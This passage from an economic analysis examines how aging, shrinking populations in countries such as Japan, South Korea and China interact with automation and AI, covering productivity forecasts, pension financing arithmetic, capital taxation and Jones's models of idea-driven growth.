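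The charge fits China better, since it has almost no immigration. But China's deaths exceed its births by 3.4 million a year, more people than the European Union gains from migration in most years, so migrants could not fill the gap. Even in smaller economies, immigration offsets less of the cost of aging than many people expect. Weil cites a projection that maintaining old-age support in the euro area will require taxes to rise by 5 percent of GDP by 2050, or by 3 percent if annual immigration were five times as high.

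Singapore has tried both automation and immigration. It has more robots per factory worker than any country except South Korea, and about three in ten people living there are foreigners without permanent residence. That has kept its workforce growing, but its total fertility rate is still below 1. Neither policy seems to do much to raise births, so a government that wants more children needs a separate policy for that.

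Working hours matter more for births than immigration does, and the three countries' record on reducing them is mixed. South Koreans worked 1,872 hours on average in 2023, about 130 more than the OECD average, and Chinese employees work about 49 hours a week. Japan has gone further, capping overtime for most workers since 2019 and for truck drivers since April 2024. According to a widely cited estimate, the cap and the shortage of drivers would leave Japan unable to move about a third of its freight by 2030 without further changes. Logistics has one of the largest robot targets in the government's strategy. Automation makes the cap easier to keep because goods can still be delivered without overworking drivers.

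Spending on robots also seems unlikely to have diverted money from families. Japan's extra spending on children is about 3.6 trillion yen a year, whereas support for Noetra averages at most 0.2 trillion. Robot spending could later help fund family support if it raises output and tax revenue.

The critics have a stronger case about what governments plan to do with the time that machines save. Japan's strategy includes safer work, fewer stoppages and moving people into more valuable jobs among the benefits of robots. Its three main goals concern market share, the number of robots in use and economic growth, not a shorter working day. This matters for parents because a warehouse that automates half its work can either send people home at four o'clock or give them other tasks until eight. Employers in a country short of workers will usually prefer the second. Parents would need separate laws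 on overtime and remote work to get shorter or more flexible hours.

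## Forecasts of living standards, pensions and growth with fewer people and more AI

Output per person is output per worker multiplied by the share of people who work. If that share falls from 70 to 50 percent over 40 years, output per worker must rise by 40 percent to keep output per person where it is. That takes productivity growth of about 0.84 percent a year.

Few countries have 70 percent of all their residents in work, but a fall from 50 to 36 percent has the same effect, because only the ratio between the starting and ending shares matters. South Korea's official projections are close to the example, with people aged 15 to 64 falling from 71 percent of the population in 2022 to 46 percent in 2072. If the share of that age group with jobs stayed the same, productivity would have to grow by 0.88 percent a year to make up for the fall.

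Most countries face a smaller decline. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development expects the shrinking working-age population to cut annual growth in GDP per person by almost 0.4 percentage points until 2050 in the emerging European economies where it invests (Butler 2025, Euronews). Later retirement also helps. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Pensions Commission, writes in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* (2025) that about half of the apparent rise in Britain's dependency ratio disappears if pension ages rise with life expectancy, so that people spend the same proportion of adult life at work. If later retirement halved the fall in the example, from 70 percent to 60 instead of 50, productivity would need to grow by only 0.39 percent a year.

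Labor productivity in the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, grew by 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to OECD figures in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). The table starts from that rate and shows how much output per person would change over 40 years in the harder example, a fall from 70 to 50 percent.

| AI's addition to yearly productivity growth | Change if the boost lasts 10 years | Change if it lasts 40 years |
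|---|---|---|
| None | −9% | −9% |
| 0.1 points | −8% | −6% |
| 0.4 points | −6% | +6% |
| 1.3 points | +3% | +52% |

Most published forecasts cover only about ten years, so the middle column is the one they support.

### What economists expect AI to add

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth between 2026 and 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. The OECD paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for countries where AI can help with much of the work, such as the United States and Britain, and gains up to 50% smaller in several other G7 countries. It attributes the gap to differences in industry mix and the pace of adoption. Japan, Italy and Germany have the oldest populations in the G7 and smaller finance and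 software industries than the United States or Britain, so the countries that most need the gains may well get less of them.

A newer OECD paper, *AI meets trade* (2026), includes trade between countries and estimates the gain in real income per person from AI at 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year. In its model, countries that are slow to adopt AI still benefit because they can import cheaper goods and services from heavy users.

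Other forecasts differ far more. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists growth estimates from Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to 30 points in a model by the research group Epoch AI. The difference between the lowest and highest forecasts is nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

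Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years. He multiplies four shares: the roughly 20 percent of tasks that AI can affect, the 23 percent of those that firms will find profitable to automate within the decade, the 27 percent of labor cost saved on each automated task, and labor's share of all costs, which is a little under three-fifths. If firms instead used AI for all the exposed tasks, and it cut the labor needed for them by 90 percent, the same calculation would give about 10 percent, or 1 point a year.

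*The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari 2026) finds that growth estimates differ largely because they assume different gains in working speed. Acemoglu and the AI company Anthropic, which analyzes how people use its models, agree that AI affects work accounting for 18 to 20 percent of wages. But people in laboratory experiments work 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while Anthropic's usage data imply 9 to 12 times. The experimental speeds lead to 0.06 percentage points of growth a year, and the speeds from usage data lead to 0.7 to 1.2.

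The low figure relies on old evidence. Its estimate of which tasks AI can affect dates from 2023, and the 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision. The best models can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. The high figure leaves out much of the time people spend checking the results, and people also tend to bring AI the tasks it does well. National statistics don't yet show which figure is closer. American productivity grew by about 1.9 percent in 2025, just below its long-run average, according to an Economist article that The Nightly reprinted as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

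the true figure to lie between the two, and closer to the high one for office work.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent in typical long-run official and private forecasts. If AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected growth of 3.5 percent in 2050, with 55 percent of adults in the labor force instead of 62. Experts attributed about half of that drop, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

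In that scenario AI raises output per worker but also lowers the share of people who work. Productivity would have to grow about 0.5 percent more a year just to offset the fall in participation. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that economists expected a much larger increase, with total factor productivity growth rising from 1 percent to 2.5 percent by 2050. Average living standards would therefore still rise faster than they do now.

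### Why very capable AI might raise output slowly

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because production is a chain of tasks and the ones machines can't do limit total output. A desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing by about 2 percent a year, as it has for 150 years.

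Jones calculates that if AI replaced all cognitive labor, which makes up about half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains. That figure matches a simple formula:

rise in output = (1 − s)^(−1/4) − 1

Here s is the share of the economy that machines take over at no cost. The exponent corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between tasks, so more of one task is a poor replacement for another.

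| Share that machines take over | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19% |
| 74% | 40% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 99% | 216% |

To raise output by the 40 percent needed in the opening example, machines would have to take over about three-quarters of the economy. But the result depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5 instead of 0.2, taking over half the economy would double output. The formula also holds inputs to the other half of the economy fixed. If displaced office workers moved into nursing or construction, output would rise further, and an aging country would gain workers where it is short of them.

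Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. By 2040, simulated income per person is only 4 percent above its old trend, and by 2060 it is 19 percent above, about half of what the example requires. Later in the century, growth speeds up much more.

### What workers pay for pensions

In a pay-as-you-go pension system, this year's contributions pay for this year's pensions. Suppose L workers each earn a wage w and pay a share t of it, and R retired people each receive a pension worth a share b of the wage. Contributions have to equal pensions, so

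t × w × L = b × w × R, which gives t = b × (R / L)

If the pension is 40 percent of the wage and there are 0.4 retired people per worker, Turner's figure for rich countries today, workers pay 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of their wages. With 0.8 retired people per worker, they pay 32 percent. The OECD expects its member countries to have 52 people aged 65 and over for every 100 of working age by 2060, and some to have more than 70. The number per worker will be higher because not everyone of working age has a job, so 0.8 is a realistic figure for the oldest countries.

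Wages cancel out of the formula, so if AI doubles wages and pensions double too, workers still pay 32 percent of their wages. Growth does make the higher rate easier to bear. If the rate goes from 16 to 32 percent, a wage rise of 24 percent, or about 0.5 percent a year for 40 years, is enough to keep take-home pay level.

A government can lower the rate workers pay by raising pensions with prices instead of wages. If wages double over 40 years while pensions keep the same purchasing power, a pension falls from 40 to 20 percent of the wage. With 0.8 pensioners per worker, workers then pay 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent, as they do today. Pensioners could buy as much as before but would be much poorer relative to everyone else. The United States does part of this, basing new pensions on past wages and then raising them only with prices.

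Raising the pension age lowers the other number in the formula, retired people per worker. If that fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the contribution rate would be 24 percent. A 2025 reform in South Korea will raise the contribution rate from 9 to 13 percent by 2033, for a pension of 43 percent of average earnings. By the formula, 13 percent supports only 0.3 retired people per contributor, and the country will have far more than that by mid-century. Its large pension fund will cover the difference for some years.

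### When less income goes to workers

Automation can also reduce the wages that fund pensions. In an economy with a GDP of 100, of which 60 goes to wages, a contribution rate of 32 percent pays for pensions of 19.2. If machines reduce wages to 45 and GDP stays the same, the government can either cut pensions by a quarter and keep the rate at 32 percent, or maintain pensions and raise the rate to about 43 percent.

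If AI also raised GDP by a third, wages would be back at 60 and the old pensions would cost 32 percent again. A falling labor share harms pensions only when GDP doesn't grow enough to keep the total wage bill from shrinking. The share also may not fall. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, it goes to zero if machines eventually do everything, but rises towards 100 percent if people permanently keep some tasks that nothing can replace.

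Higher pension contributions could speed up the shift to machines. A packer on $40,000 costs an employer $46,400 if the employer pays a 16 percent contribution and $52,800 at 32 percent. Renting a machine for $50,000 would save the employer money only at the higher rate, and once the machine replaces the packer, one fewer person pays for pensions. Karger and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider, who argue that tax systems already favor machines because firms can deduct their cost while governments tax labor. Development Asia's *Asia's Graying Workforce* warns that Asian pension systems would have fewer contributors if workers were displaced.

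The United States raised $1,748 billion from payroll taxes and $452 billion from corporate income tax in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CRFB's *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026). AEI reports that spending on Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programs for older Americans, will exceed payroll taxes and premiums by an average of 5.2 percent of GDP from 2047 to 2056, up from 2.7 percent in 2026. Corporate tax raises about 1.5 percent of GDP, and would have to raise more than two and a half times as much to cover that 2.5-point increase alone.

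### Taxing machines or owning them

In the example where labor's share falls from 60 to 45 percent, a tax of about 9 percent on all capital income would fill the gap in the pension budget. But firms may respond to higher capital taxes by investing less or moving their profits abroad, and fewer machines could mean lower wages. Taxing only profits above a normal return would do less damage, but governments find those profits hard to measure.

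Another problem is that the profits from AI may arise abroad. If a Japanese insurer replaces clerks with an American AI service, much of the income moves from Japanese wages to an American company, which Japan can't easily tax. A consumption tax avoids this problem because it falls on whoever spends money in the country, including pensioners. Japan already sets aside its consumption tax for social security. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A government could use the same tax to fund pensions, but only if the chips were in its territory.

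A government can also own part of the capital. When profits rise at the expense of wages, pension contributions fall short, but a pension fund that holds shares around the world earns more. Yango finds that AI raises the return on capital, while longer lives lower it because people save more for retirement. AI would therefore help funds that aging would otherwise hurt. Norway's state fund, built on oil revenue, owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. A country without oil has to save the money first, so today's workers would pay for their parents' pensions and their own at the same time.

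Voters and economists disagree about sharing the gains more directly. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 37 percent of economists supported a universal basic income and 72 percent supported retraining for workers affected by AI, while the general public favored both. Retraining can keep people paying contributions, but it doesn't help pensions if wages fall. In a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Cunningham summarizes, full automation within 20 years raises growth to 18 percent a year and cuts wages by about 85 percent. A pension system that relied on payroll contributions would then collapse despite the rapid growth.

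### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The forecasts so far take productivity as given. Jones (2022) argues in *The End of Economic Growth* that it depends on the number of people. Everyone can use a new vaccine design at once, whereas a loaf of bread feeds only one family. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which grows faster when more people are looking for new ones.

In the simplest version, income per person equals the stock of knowledge A, and

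growth rate of A = α × N

where N is the population and α is a constant. A stable population would produce steady growth forever. If the population falls by 1 percent a year and growth starts at 1 percent, growth is 0.99 percent the next year, then 0.98, and so on towards zero. All those shrinking gains together multiply income by about 2.7, and then it stops rising, while the population goes on falling. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

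The second version allows for ideas getting harder to find:

growth rate of A = α × N / A^β

Jones takes β to be about 3, based on studies of past research. With that value, once productivity has doubled, the same number of people produce only an eighth as much growth. If growth starts at g and the population falls at a rate η, income can never exceed (1 + β × g/η)^(1/β) times today's level. In the table, growth starts at 1 percent a year, and the TFR column is based on a generation of 30 years.

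| Yearly fall in population | TFR that leads to it | Maximum income, first version | Maximum income, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 1.8 | 7.4 times today's | 1.9 times today's |
| 1% | about 1.55 | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 2% | about 1.15 | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |

The slowdown takes generations. Jones writes that productivity needs 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its maximum in the second version. Those figures match a population falling by 0.5 percent a year. If it fell by 1 percent a year, the same formula would give about 50 to 75 years.

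Much of the slowdown would happen even if the population only stopped growing. In the second version, growth falls from 1 percent to 0.53 percent after 30 years if the population stays constant, and to 0.42 percent if it shrinks by 1 percent a year. Past growth relied on a rising number of researchers, an increase that is harder to sustain once populations level off.

Turner doubts that the number of people matters so much, because only a small minority has ever produced major advances. The scientists who developed nuclear physics between 1890 and 1945 numbered in the thousands and came mostly from Europe and the United States, which then had less than a tenth as many young people as the world has today. South Korea came first in Bloomberg's 2021 innovation index even though its population aged 20 to 40 had shrunk by a fifth since 2000.

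Jones's equations allow for this, because the amount of research stays the same if the population halves and the share of people doing research doubles. Even in rich countries, at most about one person in a hundred does research for a living, and many talented people in poorer countries never get the chance. But the share can't double forever, and South Korea's success also draws on ideas from countries with growing populations. Turner's examples show that a single shrinking country can innovate, but they don't establish that a shrinking world can.

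### If AI does the research

Jones notes that AI could keep living standards rising while the population declines, and *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) describes a similar case. The second version of the equation shows how much help from AI would be needed. With β at 3, research has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep productivity growing by 1 percent a year. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, each one has to produce about 4 percent more every year.

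AI has already done far more than that in mathematics. In December 2026 djbinder, writing on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. In theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues found in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations right, for less than $3 each on average. A typical one would take a world expert up to a day.

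Mathematics is the most favorable case for AI in research, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. New drugs need trials on patients, and new materials need factories. OpenAI reported in November that its general-purpose models could design proteins, but only about 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets, and identifying those took laboratory work. Jones similarly argues that research has weak links, because people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

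If AI could do half of research work at no cost, research output would rise once, by 19 percent, under the weak-link formula. A shrinking research workforce requires gains of 4 percent a year, so this rise would cover fewer than five years. AI would have to keep taking over more of the work, including experiments, for decades. If it eventually did all of it, the number of researchers would depend on computing power, and growth would no longer depend on population.

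AI companies give mixed evidence on how far AI has automated their own research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress.

### How fast AI and populations change

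The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI systems can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete it if the model succeeds half the time. The best public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours in METR's tests, which are mostly software-related. If that pace continued, the length would grow tenfold in a year, and in under two years models could complete tasks that take a person a working year.

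Birth policy can't change the workforce before the late 2040s, and by then AI will have changed in ways that nobody can predict from past trends. A government deciding in 2026 how many workers it will need in 2050 can forecast the number of people far more reliably than the work they will have to do.

METR measures what AI can do with software, but the economy also has to put AI to use. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, according to Jones. Cunningham reports that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI's boost to annual growth to peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and expects AI to raise GDP by only 3.7 percent by 2075. That forecast assumes far less capable AI than already exists, but hospitals, building sites and government offices do change slowly.

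Whether AI or the labor shortage comes first also depends on the kind of work. In offices, AI is arriving well before the shortage, and young Americans are already finding fewer openings in jobs exposed to AI. In Japanese elder care, the shortage has come first. A country could spend the 2030s with too many junior clerks and too few care workers. If insecure jobs then lead young people to put off having children, it would have even fewer workers in the 2050s.

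### Optimists, moderates and pessimists

Some forecasters expect machines to arrive in time and in large numbers. Bank of America, which Turner cites, estimates that there could be 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060, two-thirds of them in people's homes, but this is a guess about a product that hardly any household owns yet. James Pethokoukis, in *Reversing the global fertility collapse* (Faster, Please!), thinks that governments can do little about birth rates and should bet on growth from AI, which might also give people the time and money to have larger families. The lottery studies give little support to that hope. The case that machines will arrive in time is strong for desk work, but for all other work it depends on robots.

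Turner takes the middle position that gradual population decline is manageable with or without spectacular AI. Turner argues that a total fertility rate between 1.5 and 2 is probably better for people than one above replacement, because it leaves more capital and housing for each person. Turner also points out that the share of adult life spent working has fallen by at least 60 percent since the early nineteenth century, while GDP per person in rich countries has risen 15-fold. Since 2005, GDP per person has grown by 0.4 percent a year in Britain, with high immigration, and by 0.6 percent a year in Japan, with a shrinking population.

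The opening arithmetic supports Turner for countries with moderate fertility, where 0.4 percent a year of extra productivity is within most forecasts for AI. It supports Turner less for South Korea, and Turner accepts that East Asia's very low fertility rates would cause serious problems if they lasted. Shortages of jobs and of workers can happen at once in different industries, as Rees's contrast between finance and health care suggests, although Turner calls it absurd to fear both.

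The pessimists argue that a shrinking population would still be harmful even if machines did the work. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the economist Robin Hanson: "Population decline implies innovation decline." Part of the reason is that fewer people buy new products, and AI that does research can't replace those customers. A drug that costs $1 billion to develop and earns $100 per patient needs 10 million patients to pay for itself, and a disease that affects 12 million people today may affect only 6 million after the population halves. AI could solve this by cutting the development cost to $500 million, but the cost would have to keep falling as long as the population did.

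Public debt is the other fixed cost. If a government's debt equals a year's GDP, growth of 1 percent lets it borrow 1 percent of GDP a year without raising its debt relative to GDP. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year while output per person grows by 1 percent, total output stays flat and the government loses that room to borrow. Japan's public debt is more than twice its GDP, so to keep that ratio stable, its government must raise taxes or cut spending by more than 2 percent of GDP a year for each percentage point of lost growth. Japan's debt could therefore become harder to carry even if output per person rose steadily.
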